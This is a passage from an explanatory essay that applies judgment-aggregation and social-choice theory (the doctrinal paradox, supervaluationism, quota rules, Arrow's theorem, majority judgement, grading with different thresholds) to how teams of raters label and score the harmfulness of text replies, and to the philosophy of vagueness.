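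List and colleagues get subvaluationism by replacing one condition, consequence-closed truth, with rejection-closed truth, which works in the opposite direction. For example, if neither "it is degrading" nor "it is aimed at a person" is true overall, then "it is one or the other" must not be true overall either. The only function that meets the new set of conditions makes a sentence true overall if it is true from at least one perspective.

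A team that needs a yes or a no for every text will want the overall evaluation to be classical, but no function can meet this condition along with the other four. A classical evaluation is closed in both ways, so the function would have to accept a sentence only if every perspective supports it, and also accept it whenever at least one does. This is impossible when there are two or more perspectives.

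Dropping sensitivity removes the impossibility, but the only remaining functions pick one perspective in advance and copy it, regardless of the others. Social choice theorists call this a dictatorship, and Arrow's theorem about combining preferences follows from the same result. List and colleagues connect this result with epistemicism, the view that only one of the cut-offs that seem acceptable is correct. The result likewise implies that there is a decisive perspective without identifying it.

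### Why only unanimity is left

List and colleagues' proof is about which groups of perspectives can make a sentence true overall. Independence means that whether a sentence is true overall depends only on which perspectives support it. A group is a winning coalition for a sentence if the sentence is true overall whenever exactly that group supports it. The steps below illustrate the proof with the three raters.

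1. A coalition that wins for one sentence wins for all. Suppose Ana and Ben win for "degrading". If they call a reply degrading but not aimed at a person, and Cara thinks it is neither, "degrading" is true overall, and therefore so is "degrading or aimed at a person". Only Ana and Ben support that longer sentence, so they win for it too. Now suppose they call another reply aimed at a person but not degrading, while Cara again thinks it is neither. The longer sentence is still true overall, and so is "not degrading", because everyone accepts it. It follows that the reply is aimed at a person, and only Ana and Ben support this. They therefore win for "aimed at a person" as well.
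2. A winning coalition still wins when more people join it. Suppose Ana wins alone. If she calls a reply degrading and Ben calls it aimed at a person, "degrading" is true overall. So "degrading or aimed at a person" is true overall, and both of them support it.
3. If two coalitions win, so do the people who belong to both. Suppose Ana and Ben win together, and so do Ana and Cara, as they would under majority rule. On the answers in the first table, "degrading" and "aimed at a person" are then both true overall, so their conjunction must be true too. But only Ana supports the conjunction. She must therefore be a winning coalition by herself.
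4. Repeating the third step leads to a smallest winning coalition, whose members belong to every other winning coalition. It has at least one member, because a sentence that everyone rejects is never true overall. A sentence is true overall exactly when all the members of this smallest coalition accept it.
5. Anyone outside the smallest coalition could never affect the result. Sensitivity rules that out, so the smallest coalition must contain everybody.

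The conclusion changes if the overall result must be classical, meaning that either a sentence or its negation is true. Then for any coalition, either that coalition wins or everyone else does. If neither Ana nor Ben wins alone, Ben and Cara win together, and so do Ana and Cara. Cara is the only person in both pairs, so by the third step she wins alone. One of the three therefore always decides everything, and sensitivity fails for the other two.

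### Letting some answers settle others

A team that wants to keep counting votes has to give up one of the conditions. Independence is probably the easiest to give up, because the answer to "does it break the policy?" is plainly related to the answers about degradation and aim.

A premise-based rule takes a majority vote on the basic questions and derives the other answers from the results. If the basic questions are the two conditions, the team removes the sneering reply. The rule gives consistent results, and it suits a policy that defines its own terms, since the policy names the conditions. But it would also lead the employees to approve a sacrifice that all of them oppose. List and Pettit also point out that people may disagree about which questions are basic. One rater may reason from the conditions to a verdict, while another may be more confident that the reply is too trivial to forbid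 and conclude that it can't have been degrading.

Priority rules generalise this approach. The team puts the questions in order and takes a majority vote on each one that earlier answers don't already settle. The results are always consistent, but they depend on the order.

| Order of questions | Degrading? | Aimed at a person? | Breaks the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two conditions, then the policy | yes | yes | yes (follows) |
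| The policy, then "degrading" | yes | no (follows) | no |
| The policy, then "aimed at a person" | no (follows) | yes | no |

The three rows are Ana's, Ben's and Cara's own answers. Whoever writes the form therefore decides which rater's answers are adopted, even though every answer comes from a vote or follows from one.

Raters can also influence the result by answering dishonestly. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, show that raters can generally gain from voting strategically when the order of the questions can affect the outcome. Suppose the team votes on the conditions first and Ben cares mainly about keeping the reply up. If he votes "not degrading", against his real opinion, only Ana votes "degrading", so the condition fails and the reply stays up.

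Distance-based rules choose the consistent set of answers that differs least from the raters' own, without ranking the questions. The usual measure, the Hamming distance, counts the answers on which two sheets differ. Ana's sheet differs from Ben's on two answers and from Cara's on two, so choosing it for the group gives a total distance of 4. Ben's and Cara's sheets also give 4. The only other consistent sheet, with "no" to all three questions, gives 5, so the rule ends in a three-way tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same result for three judges with the same pattern of votes.

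The tie depends on how one measures distance. Duddy and Piggins objected that the Hamming distance counts some disagreements twice. Ana and Ben disagree about whether the reply is aimed at a person, and their disagreement about the policy follows from that. Duddy and Piggins instead count the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one sheet into the other. This puts Ana one step from Ben and one from Cara, while Ben and Cara remain two steps apart. Ana's sheet now has the lowest total, 2 against 3 for each of the others, so the reply breaks the policy. Their correction is sensible, but it means that a technical choice of distance measure decides whether the team removes the reply. Distance-based rules can also be very slow to compute when there are many questions, and those that use the Hamming distance are generally open to strategic voting.

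List and colleagues describe another way to give up independence, using a non-classical logic. In this logic, a basic sentence has the value "neither" whenever perspectives disagree about it, and the value of a compound sentence depends only on the values of its parts. For the sneering reply, "it is degrading or it is not" is therefore also "neither", although all three raters accept that sentence. Some philosophers welcome this result because they doubt that an either-or sentence can be true when neither half is, but a labelling team would still have no label for the reply.

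### Requiring more than a majority

Another option is to keep counting each question separately but require more votes. The number needed depends on how closely the questions are connected. A set of sentences is minimally inconsistent if its members cannot all be true, but removing any one of them leaves a consistent set. The size of the largest such set on the form is *k*. List and colleagues restate a theorem that Dietrich and List proved in 2007: if a sentence is accepted only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the perspectives support it, the accepted sentences are always consistent.

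On the two-condition form, *k* is 3, because the largest minimally inconsistent set has three sentences: "it is degrading", "it is aimed at a person" and "it does not break the policy". Any two of these can be true together, as the raters' answers show, but all three cannot. A sentence therefore needs more than two thirds of the votes to be accepted, which means all three votes on a panel of three and at least four on a panel of five.

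Four votes out of five are enough. If each of the three sentences had four supporters, only one rater would be missing from each group, so at least two raters would support all three sentences. Those raters would have contradicted themselves, which the theorem assumes raters never do. Exactly two thirds is not enough, since each sentence in the original example has two votes out of three.

The quota rises as a policy adds conditions. With four conditions, the largest minimally inconsistent set contains all four and the denial that the reply breaks the policy, so *k* is 5 and the share must exceed four fifths. A panel of five would have to be unanimous. List and Pettit described an earlier version of the theorem in which *k* was simply the number of questions. For ten unrelated questions, that version would require more than nine tenths of the votes, although a bare majority on each could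 not produce a contradiction.

High quotas leave gaps. Suppose a label needs four votes out of five. Three raters think a reply meets both conditions, one thinks it is only degrading, and one thinks it is only aimed at a person. "Degrading" and "aimed at a person" each get four votes and pass. "Breaks the policy" gets three and fails, and its negation fails with two. The team has then accepted both conditions without accepting what follows from them. It could add the missing conclusion, but it would be labelling the reply as a violation on three votes when other labels need four. Only requiring unanimity makes the results deductively closed without such additions, and that is supervaluationism again.

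Dietrich and List allow different sentences to have different quotas, and their result unexpectedly shows that the two-condition form can always be completed consistently. For a panel of *n* raters, consistency requires the quotas in each minimally inconsistent set of *k* sentences to add up to more than *n*(*k* − 1). To leave no gaps, the quotas for a sentence and its negation must add up to no more than *n* + 1. Suppose a panel of five needs all five votes for "degrading", "aimed at a person" or "breaks the policy", but only one vote for the negation of each. The quotas for the set of three sentences above then add up to 5 + 5 + 1 = 11, which is more than 5 × 2 = 10. The quotas for a sentence and its negation add up to 5 + 1 = 6, which is the maximum allowed. The remaining sets also meet the consistency condition, so the rule always produces a complete and consistent answer sheet.

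This doesn't refute the theorem of List and colleagues, which doesn't apply to a form with so few questions. Suppose the team adds the question "is it degrading but not aimed at a person?" If all five raters find a reply degrading and one thinks it is not aimed at anyone, the rule accepts "degrading" and "not aimed at a person", so it must also accept the new sentence, which only that rater supports. By independence, it must then accept the new sentence whenever that rater alone supports it. But if that rater finds a different reply degrading but not aimed at a person, and the other four find it not degrading, the rule will label it both "not degrading" and "degrading but not aimed at a person".

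On the short form, the rule remains consistent because it lets any single rater block a reply from being condemned. That may be a good policy for a team that dislikes removing speech, but it is a choice about which mistakes to risk. A team that worried more about harm could reverse it by asking whether replies are "respectful" instead of "degrading".

### Raters in a line

Majority rule can also work if raters disagree only in certain ways. The paradox arises only when all three patterns of answers in the first table occur. If nobody answered as Cara did, no rater would accept both "it is aimed at a person" and "it does not break the policy". Since two majorities of the same panel always share at least one member, these sentences could not both get a majority, and the contradiction could not arise. List and colleagues call profiles of this kind value-restricted.

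A more familiar case is unidimensional alignment, which *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) uses to avoid the paradox. Raters are aligned if we can arrange them in a line so that, for every sentence on the form, those who accept it are at one end and those who reject it are at the other. With an odd number of raters, the majority on each sentence then includes the middle rater. The majority's answers are therefore the same as the middle rater's, and they are consistent because the middle rater's answers are.

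The five raters of the blunt replies satisfy this condition when they label each reply separately. In order, their thresholds are 10, 30, 60, 240 and 1,440 minutes. At 45 minutes, the first two raters say "harmful" and the other three do not. At 300 minutes, all but the fifth say "harmful". The raters who say "harmful" are always those with the lowest thresholds. The majority therefore agrees with the middle rater, whose threshold is 60 minutes, on all 10,000 replies, so it never calls one reply harmful and a longer-lasting one harmless.

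The middle rater is not a dictator, because another rater can become the middle one. If the third rater's threshold rose to 300 minutes, the fourth rater would be in the middle and the majority would say "harmful" from 240 minutes. However, a panel with an even number of raters can tie. Without the fifth rater, the two middle thresholds would be 30 and 60 minutes, and the panel would split two to two on every reply from 30 to 59 minutes.

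List and colleagues suggest that disagreement over the cut-off for a single vague word might be aligned in this way. That depends on the questions as well as the word. Suppose the team wants training pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless reply, and asks whether the 240-minute and 30-minute replies form such a pair. The first two raters say no because they think the 30-minute reply is harmful. The fifth thinks the 240-minute reply is harmless, so also says no. Only the third and fourth say yes.

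| Sentence | Raters who accept it | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| The 240-minute reply is harmful | 4 of 5 | yes |
| The 30-minute reply is not harmful | 3 of 5 | yes |
| The 240-minute reply is harmful and the 30-minute reply is not | 2 of 5 | no |

The doctrinal paradox can therefore arise from one vague word and one scale, even when the raters disagree only about the threshold. The two raters who accept the third sentence are in the middle of the line, with people who reject it on both sides. Reordering the raters would not help. Once a panel has three or more different thresholds, a suitable question of this kind can single out the raters at any one of them, and those raters would have to be at one of the line's two ends. The team can avoid the contradiction by voting on single replies and working out the pairs from the results, which would give the middle rater's answer, yes. This is a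 premise-based rule, though an unusually natural one.

### Cut-offs and raters as perspectives

List and colleagues leave open what perspectives are. Their theorems hold whether perspectives are raters or precisifications, which for the blunt replies are cut-offs. But we can't automatically draw conclusions about a panel of raters from a result about what is true on every cut-off.

If the perspectives are cut-offs, the theorems bear directly on what is true, because supervaluationists think that truth depends on the admissible cut-offs. Unrestricted domain is the awkward condition here, because a word has only one set of admissible cut-offs at a time, whereas a labelling team needs a rule for any answers its raters might give. List and colleagues therefore prove a version for a single fixed profile. This version replaces independence with the condition that sentences true on exactly the same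 perspectives have the same overall status, and it requires overall truth to be consistent as well as consequence-closed. If each perspective also makes the difference between some pair of sentences, supervaluationism is again the only possibility.

There may also be infinitely many cut-offs, for example if one can fall at any fraction of a minute. List and colleagues show that the results about supervaluationism and subvaluationism still hold in this case, and that it is still impossible to meet all the conditions with classical truth. The dictatorship result fails, because if sensitivity is dropped, infinitely many perspectives can have a classical overall evaluation that doesn't simply copy one of them. List and colleagues leave the relation between such cases and Williamson's epistemicism to later work, so the link to epistemicism is firmest when there are finitely many candidate boundaries.

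If the perspectives are raters, the theorems require each rater to answer every question without contradiction. Real raters get tired, skip questions and sometimes say that a case is borderline. A team can still use the theorems to learn which kinds of answer sheet a voting rule can produce. To treat the results as claims about truth, the team must also assume that the panel's answers determine which labels are correct. This assumption is the constitution view, with five people standing in for the community. On the evidence view, the same five answers could accompany different facts, so they don't determine which labels are correct.

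This matters for the dictatorship result, because an epistemicist can accept that one cut-off is decisive without supposing that anyone on the panel has it. If the boundary of "harmful" is at 57 minutes, as in the earlier illustration of epistemicism, none of the five raters has the correct threshold, and even the third wrongly calls the replies at 57, 58 and 59 minutes harmless.

A supervaluationist who wants to treat the panel's unanimity as truth must instead assume that the raters' thresholds cover the range of admissible cut-offs and don't go beyond it. Suppose a cut-off of 2,000 minutes is also admissible, but the team hired nobody who uses it. The 1,440-minute reply is then borderline, although all five raters call it harmful. A rater who misunderstood the word could also break unanimity about a clear case. Hiring more raters helps cover the missing cut-offs but makes it more likely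 that somebody has misunderstood the word.

Majorities are harder still to carry over, because they depend on how many perspectives there are on each side. If every whole minute from 10 to 1,440 is an admissible cut-off, there are 1,431 cut-offs. The 60-minute reply is harmful on only 51 of them, or about 4%, whereas 60% of the raters call it harmful. The first reply that is harmful on a majority of the cut-offs is the 725-minute one. The raters' majority line is at 60 minutes because of how often people use each threshold, and supervaluationism does not give a cut-off more weight for being more widely used.

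### Consistent labels can still be wrong

A team that wants only consistency can call every reply harmful, or copy the fifth rater's labels and ignore the other four raters. The median rater's labels represent the five better, but they are no more consistent. If the boundary is at 57 minutes, the median rater has mislabelled three replies, and no contradiction reveals this. If nothing settles where the boundary is, removing contradictions from the dataset does not create a fact about whether the 60-minute reply is harmful.

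*Collective Intelligence through Aggregation* (2026), by List and Franz Dietrich, treats consistency, resistance to strategic voting and finding the truth as separate challenges. *How groups make good decisions* (2026), a summary of the work from List's university, LMU Munich, explains that a rule can often meet only some of these challenges when the questions are complex and connected. The median does comparatively well. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton found that the median of almost 800 guesses at an ox's weight was surprisingly close to the real figure. The summary explains that such accuracy requires people to judge independently and to have a good enough chance of neither overestimating nor underestimating the correct value. Like Condorcet's theorem, this assumes that there is a correct value.

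Some researchers use majority labels without making that assumption. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares moral judgements by people and by language models. Three people judged each item, and the researchers used the majority answer as "a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth". They left items without a usable majority out of the relevant score.

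## Raters with different thresholds and harms with several dimensions

Some projects ask raters to rank replies by how harmful they are, or to score their severity, instead of asking for a yes or no. Ranking seems safer for a vague word because raters can agree that one reply is worse than another without agreeing on where "harmful" begins. The five raters agree on the order of the blunt replies, for example, but those replies differ only in how long the upset lasts. Real texts usually differ in more ways.

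### Rankings that run in a circle

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara compare three replies. One insults the reader, one reveals the reader's secret and one gives careless medical advice.

| Rater | Most harmful | Second | Least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | insult | secret | advice |
| Ben | secret | advice | insult |
| Cara | advice | insult | secret |

Ana and Cara think the insult is worse than the secret, Ana and Ben think the secret is worse than the advice, and Ben and Cara think the advice is worse than the insult. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, but together they form a cycle, so no ranking of the three replies can agree with all three majorities. Condorcet discovered this pattern and published it in 1785, along with his jury theorem.

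The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns any rule that combines several people's rankings into one collective ranking. List and colleagues derive it from their result about dictatorship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions, restated here for raters.

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any combination of rankings, including rankings with ties.
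2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if every rater ranks one reply above another, so does the result.
4. Nondictatorship: there is no rater whose strict preferences the result always follows, whatever the others think.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the way the result ranks two replies depends only on how each rater ranks those two.

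If there are more than two replies, no rule meets all five conditions.

Voting on each pair fails the second condition, and the Borda count, which gives points for position, fails the fifth. Suppose raters rank four replies, A to D, giving four points to the most harmful, three to the next, and so on. Ana ranks them A, B, C, D, while Ben and Cara rank them B, A, C, D. Reply B then has 11 points and A has 10. If Ana moves B to the bottom of her list, B falls to 9 points and A ranks as the most harmful, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is worse than B. Ana might do this on purpose, and Borda is said to have replied to critics who raised this point that he intended his scheme for honest people.

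A team can also escape the theorem if it knows that some combinations of rankings will not occur. Suppose raters rank a gentle, a frank and a harsh version of the same criticism by how good they are. Each rater has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that an odd number of such raters never produces a cycle, and that the middle rater's favourite comes top. The insult, the secret and the advice do not fit this pattern, because whichever we place in the middle, one of the three raters ranks it last.

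### Grades instead of rankings

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that work from rankings. A rater who grades one reply "severe" and another "mild" conveys more than which is worse, because grading them "severe" and "serious" would produce the same ranking. For example, the three raters could use five grades (none, mild, moderate, serious and severe), and the team could take the middle of the three raters' grades for each reply.

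| Reply | Ana | Ben | Cara | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | severe | none | moderate | moderate |
| Secret | serious | severe | mild | serious |
| Advice | mild | mild | serious | mild |

The raters still rank the replies as before, but the medians don't form a cycle. The secret comes first, then the insult, then the advice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, median grading by an odd number of people can meet all five of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. The fifth becomes easier to meet because the result for two replies may now depend on the grades each rater gave them, not only on their order. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem left this possibility out. But the median ranking can differ from the majority's. Here it places the secret above the insult, although two of the three raters think the insult is worse.

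Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, based a voting method called majority judgement on grades. It ranks candidates by their median grade and uses the other grades to separate candidates with the same median. They observed that people who need practical results already use grades, for instance in wine competitions and Olympic figure skating. They preferred the median to the more usual average because it is harder to manipulate. Cara graded the medical advice "serious", and its median was "mild". If she exaggerates and says "severe", the median stays "mild", whereas an average would rise.

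Their method depends on what they call a common language of grades. They take Arrow's theorem to mean that people who lack one cannot reach consistent collective decisions. They insist that a grade is a message about merit, not a measure of the judge's satisfaction, since a judge may dislike a wine and still grade it highly for its qualities. *Election by Majority Judgment* illustrates the difference with the 2002 French presidential election. Many socialists detested Jacques Chirac but were delighted when he crushed Jean-Marie Le Pen. His opponent affected how satisfied they were with his victory, but need not have affected their view of his merits.

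This defence suits harm fairly well. A rater can laugh at a cruel joke and still grade it "severe", and the grade need not change even if the next text is a death threat. But raters who are all trying to report severity may still mean different things by "severe".

### The same opinions with different scores

The philosopher Michael Morreau notes in the encyclopedia's article on Arrow that Balinski and Laraki never define a common language precisely. He had examined the idea in *Grading in Groups* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2016). In his example, a lenient and a strict teacher grade two students, Jack and Jill. The same difficulty arises when two raters score two replies for severity from 1 (mild) to 5 (severe).

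If we could measure how bad two raters find each reply on a common scale from 0 to 100, we might find that the first thinks reply A is much worse than B, while the second thinks B is somewhat worse than A. If they share thresholds, a score of 2 might start at 20 points, 3 at 40, 4 at 60 and 5 at 80. But the first rater could instead be lenient and start those scores at 40, 80, 90 and 95, while the second is strict and starts them at 20, 40, 55 and 60.

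| | First rater | Second rater | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad A seems | 85 | 50 | 67.5 |
| How bad B seems | 45 | 65 | 55 |
| Score for A, shared thresholds | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Score for B, shared thresholds | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Score for A, different thresholds | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Score for B, different thresholds | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |

Reply A has the higher average score when the raters share thresholds, but reply B does when their thresholds differ, even though neither rater's opinion of either reply has changed. A team that sees only the scores cannot tell that this has happened.

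Morreau asks when a rule for combining grades is sound. Roughly, a sound rule ranks one item above another only if the item is also higher in the graders' collective opinion, whichever of the possible thresholds they were using. He shows that a rule can be sound if everyone's thresholds are known to be the same, but that no rule meeting Arrow's conditions is sound if there is enough uncertainty about the thresholds.

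Median grades can track a group's opinions when the raters share the same thresholds. With an odd number of raters, the middle opinion of a reply can stand for the group's. The rater with that opinion also gives the middle grade, because everyone converts opinions into grades in the same way. So if reply A has a higher median grade than reply B, the group's opinion of A is also harsher.

The second half follows from how little the team can infer from a score when a rater might have almost any thresholds.

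1. A rater gives A a 3 and B a 2. The team learns that this rater finds A worse. With other thresholds, the same opinion would have produced a 5 and a 1.
2. A sound rule must fit the raters' collective opinion in both cases. Their opinions are the same in both, so the rule cannot rank A above B in one and B above A in the other.
3. The rule therefore cannot rely on the size of the gap between scores. It can use only the order in which each rater put the replies.
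4. If there are three or more replies, Arrow's theorem applies to any rule that uses only their order.

A full proof must also cover replies that get the same score, since a tie may hide a difference of opinion. The impossibility result holds only with at least three replies. A simple vote can always rank two, though two are enough to show how thresholds distort an average.

Morreau's theorem depends on how much the raters' thresholds might differ. It shows that a team cannot escape Arrow's problem just by replacing rankings with a scale, because the scale helps only to the extent that the team has reason to think raters use it alike. It doesn't show that severity scores are usually misleading, since people who speak the same language do not use "mild" and "severe" in every conceivable way, and hardly anyone would score a credible death threat as 1.

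Different thresholds can even be useful. Morreau and Lyon (2016), in *How common standards can diminish collective intelligence*, simulated groups of physicians and found that sharing grading standards can make a group worse at discovering facts. *Supergrading* (2020) introduces a way to derive a ranking from grades even if each person uses a different set, and explains that diverse standards let the ranking separate more items.

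For example, the five raters of the blunt replies have different thresholds, so counting their "harmful" votes sorts the replies into six groups in the right order. If all five had a threshold of 60 minutes, the count would sort the replies into only two groups. Different thresholds therefore help a team that wants to know which replies are worse, provided the raters agree about the order. They don't help the team decide which of the six groups are harmful.

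### Several dimensions in one rater's head

Ana, Ben and Cara ranked their three replies differently because the replies do different kinds of harm. A single rater comparing such replies also has to combine several considerations. Here are three other replies, with the intensity of the upset measured from 0 to 10.

| Reply | Minutes of upset | Intensity | Readers upset |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 300 | 2 | 20 |
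| Q | 200 | 8 | 10 |
| R | 100 | 5 | 30 |

Reply P is worse than Q in duration and number of readers, Q is worse than R in duration and intensity, and R is worse than P in intensity and number of readers. Even a single rater who always chose the reply that was worse in more respects would therefore judge P worse than Q, Q worse than R, and R worse than P. In 1954, Kenneth May offered this explanation for experiments in which individuals' preferences often formed cycles.

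If we treat dimensions as raters, Arrow's theorem seems to rule out any satisfactory way of combining them. The philosopher Susan Hurley denied that the theorem applies to moral criteria, because a criterion, unlike a voter, can rank the same alternatives in only one way. If P upset its readers for less time than Q, instead of more, P or Q would be a different reply, so a rule for combining dimensions need not allow for that ranking. This is a good objection to the condition of unrestricted domain. But Morreau has shown that related theorems, which use other conditions and concern a single set of rankings, might sometimes apply to criteria.

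### Does combining dimensions cause vagueness?

Grinsell (2017), in *Semantic Indecision*, argues that problems of this kind cause vagueness. His main example is "healthy", which depends on blood pressure, cholesterol and other criteria. If these criteria take the place of Arrow's voters, at least one of Arrow's conditions must fail. Grinsell thinks that indifference stops being transitive. One person may rank equal to a second for health, and the second equal to a third, although the first and third do not rank equal. The second premise of a sorites argument seems true because neighbouring cases rank equal. But if ranking equal is not transitive, we cannot infer that the first and last cases in the series also rank equal.

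Grinsell, in *An argument for vagueness with holes*, gives a geometrical version that uses a theorem by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky. Elena and Nino want to camp together on the shore of a circular lake. They want a rule that selects any spot they both choose (unanimity), ignores who chose which spot (anonymity), and does not move the campsite far when one of them changes their choice slightly (continuity). They might try the midpoint of the shorter stretch of shore between their choices. If Elena chooses 0 degrees and Nino 170, they camp at 85. But if Nino moves to 190, the shorter stretch is on the other side of the lake, and the campsite jumps to 275. Chichilnisky proved that no rule for a circle meets all three conditions.

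Grinsell argues that the standards for applying a vague word also form a space with a hole in it, like the shore around the lake. Unanimity among the standards explains why the clear cases are clear, while continuity and anonymity make it seem that one small step never matters. These three conditions conflict, so the premises of the sorites argument do too. His evidence is the word "full", which depends only on volume. Its standards lie on a line instead of a circle, so the conflict does not arise, and people readily reject the claim that a full theatre would still be full with one fewer seat occupied.

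D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, welcome Grinsell's use of social choice theory but think he conflates two kinds of indifference. In Arrow's framework, two things rank equally for harm only if they are exactly equally harmful, and that relation is transitive. A sorites argument is tempting because neighbouring cases are hard to tell apart, but one may still be slightly worse. D'Ambrosio and Hedden make a similar objection to his use of Chichilnisky's theorem, which concerns how the overall ranking responds when the input rankings change. In a sorites series the ranking stays fixed, and the puzzle is that two neighbours in it fall on opposite sides of a line.

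The blunt replies support this criticism, since they are ranked in a fixed order on a single dimension. The raters' thresholds also lie on a line, so a team could adopt their average, 356 minutes, and averaging satisfies unanimity, anonymity and continuity. Yet "harmful" is still vague when applied to the series. Grinsell argues that even the threshold for "tall" depends on several things, such as what is normal and how a person ranks within a group, and he could say the same about a threshold in minutes of upset. This may partly explain why raters choose different thresholds, but it does not answer the objection that a sorites argument arises even when the ranking is fixed.

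### Vague comparisons

D'Ambrosio and Hedden instead hold that a context supplies the dimensions of a word like "healthy" and a set of admissible ways to combine them into an overall ranking. On their account, a comparison is determinately true if it is true under every admissible way of combining the dimensions, and determinately false if it is false under every one. So whether "more harmful than" is vague depends on how many ways of combining the dimensions are admissible.

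If each dimension of harm gives only a ranking of replies, and Arrow's conditions all hold, it makes no sense to call one reply more harmful than another overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this hard to believe, because people successfully use words like "healthy" without restricting them to one dimension.

Extra conditions might instead leave exactly one rule. May proved that one set of conditions permits only majority rule among the dimensions, which leads to cycles. John Weymark studied another set, which permits only a rule that counts one reply as at least as harmful as another if it is at least as bad on every dimension, and leaves the two unranked if each is worse in some respect. Both sets require all dimensions to count equally, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden see no reason to accept that requirement. The reason for treating voters equally is fairness, which doesn't apply to dimensions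 such as duration and intensity.

They think it most likely that there are many admissible ways, because dimensions often supply more than an order. Sixty minutes is twice as long as 30, for example. Suppose intensity also has meaningful ratios. One family of rules that D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss then multiplies the dimensions after raising each to a power. A simple version for the replies is

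harm = minutes × intensity^*k*

where a larger *k* gives more weight to intensity. Compare a reply that upsets its reader for 60 minutes at intensity 8 with a series of replies that do so at intensity 4 for longer and longer. If *k* is 1, a reply in the series becomes as harmful as the first one at 120 minutes. If *k* is 2, this happens at 240 minutes, and if *k* is 3, at 480. If every value of *k* from 1 to 3 is admissible, the milder reply is determinately less harmful below 120 minutes and determinately more harmful above 480. For any duration between those two, it is indeterminate which reply is worse.

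The boundaries at 120 and 480 minutes are as artificial as any others, because comparisons are open to sorites arguments too. D'Ambrosio and Hedden give one for "at least as healthy as". They compare Bill, who has excellent muscles and joints but a mediocre heart, with a series of possible Suzys, each with a slightly better heart than the last.

Some philosophers would say that between 120 and 480 minutes neither reply is at least as harmful as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden are inclined to say that one is, but it is indeterminate which. Their account does not require a particular theory of vagueness, so an epistemicist can accept it and add that a single value of *k* is correct but unknowable. None of these views gives a team a way to find out which reply is worse at 200 minutes. Asking raters to choose the more harmful of two replies removes the need for a threshold, but does not remove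 vagueness unless the replies differ along a single dimension or one is worse in every respect.

A rater could combine the dimensions by grading each one from "mild" to "severe" and taking the median. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, recommends majority judgement for the similar task of one scientist choosing between theories on several criteria, and shows that it avoids Arrow's impossibility. For harm, this would require a "severe" duration to be comparable with a "severe" intensity. D'Ambrosio and Hedden note that many people regard comparisons between different adjectives as meaningless, as in "this table is heavier than that sofa is heavy". The problem of a common language of grades therefore arises again between the dimensions that one rater considers.

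### Comparisons that stay determinate

Some comparisons are determinate even when it is vague how to combine the dimensions of harm. If one reply upsets more readers than another, for longer and more intensely, it is more harmful however the dimensions are weighted. This is Arrow's weak Pareto condition applied to dimensions, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden call it "almost incontestable". Under a stronger version, a reply is more harmful than another if it is worse in at least one respect and better in none. A reply that causes 90 minutes of upset at intensity 8 is then determinately more harmful than one that causes 60 minutes at the same intensity, even if it is unclear whether either reply is harmful.

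Some simple scoring methods get even these cases wrong. Suppose a team counts how many of three thresholds a reply passes: more than an hour of upset, intensity above 5, and more than ten readers. A reply that upsets 11 readers for 61 minutes at intensity 6 passes all three, and so does one that upsets 1,000 readers for a week at intensity 10. The method therefore treats them as equally harmful. D'Ambrosio and Hedden make this objection to the linguist Galit Sassoon's theory that "more intelligent than" compares people by counting the dimensions on which each reaches a threshold.

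The share of determinate comparisons falls quickly as dimensions are added. If two dimensions are unrelated and there are no ties, one reply is worse than the other on both dimensions in half of all pairs. With three dimensions, one reply is worse on all of them in a quarter of pairs, and with five, in one in sixteen. In practice, more intense upset probably tends to last longer, which would raise these shares. Raters also have to agree on what the dimensions are. A rater who thinks that distress at learning the truth is not harm will not accept minutes of such distress as a dimension.

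A team can reduce the remaining uncertainty by giving all its raters the same anchor examples, sample replies with fixed scores. It might tell them that the 60-minute blunt reply scores 2 and the 1,440-minute reply scores 4. The lenient and strict raters would then have less room to use the scale differently. The anchors would still not settle whether a 300-minute reply scores 2, 3 or 4.

Anchors can also settle how to weigh dimensions. If the team declares that 240 minutes at intensity 4 is exactly as severe as 60 minutes at intensity 8, only *k* = 2 fits the formula, and every comparison of duration with intensity has an answer. But a team could choose 120 minutes instead and be just as faithful to the ordinary meaning of "more harmful". Its raters would agree with one another, but their answers would differ from those of the first team's raters.

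## Settling borderline cases by decision

A team that writes its own anchor examples is choosing an answer rather than looking for the right one. The decision view understands the vote in the same way. Suppose the team adopts the result of the five raters' vote as a rule, so that its site hides any reply that upsets its reader for 60 minutes or more. "Harmful" is then the correct label for the 60-minute reply, though it would be incorrect under a rule that started at 90. Speed limits work the same way. Nobody discovered that 51 kilometres an hour is too fast for a town and 50 is not, but once a council adopts a limit of 50, there is a fact about who has broken it.

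In *Vagueness as Indecision*, the philosopher Robbie Williams distinguishes being red from being treated as red for some practical purpose. A driver who stops at a stop sign that has faded to pink treats it as red without believing that it is. Sometimes the practical question is the only sensible one. A cook making meringues has to add sugar when the egg whites just form stiff peaks. If adding it now will produce excellent meringues, it would be perverse to keep wondering whether the whites are really just stiff. Williams explores the idea that all borderline cases are like this, developing MacFarlane's view that people have plans for using a vague word. If so, the team has to decide what to do with the 60-minute reply, and the answer can depend on the purpose. A site for children might hide replies at 10 minutes or more, and a site for professional critics at 1,440 or more, without contradicting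 each other.

### True, authoritative and fair

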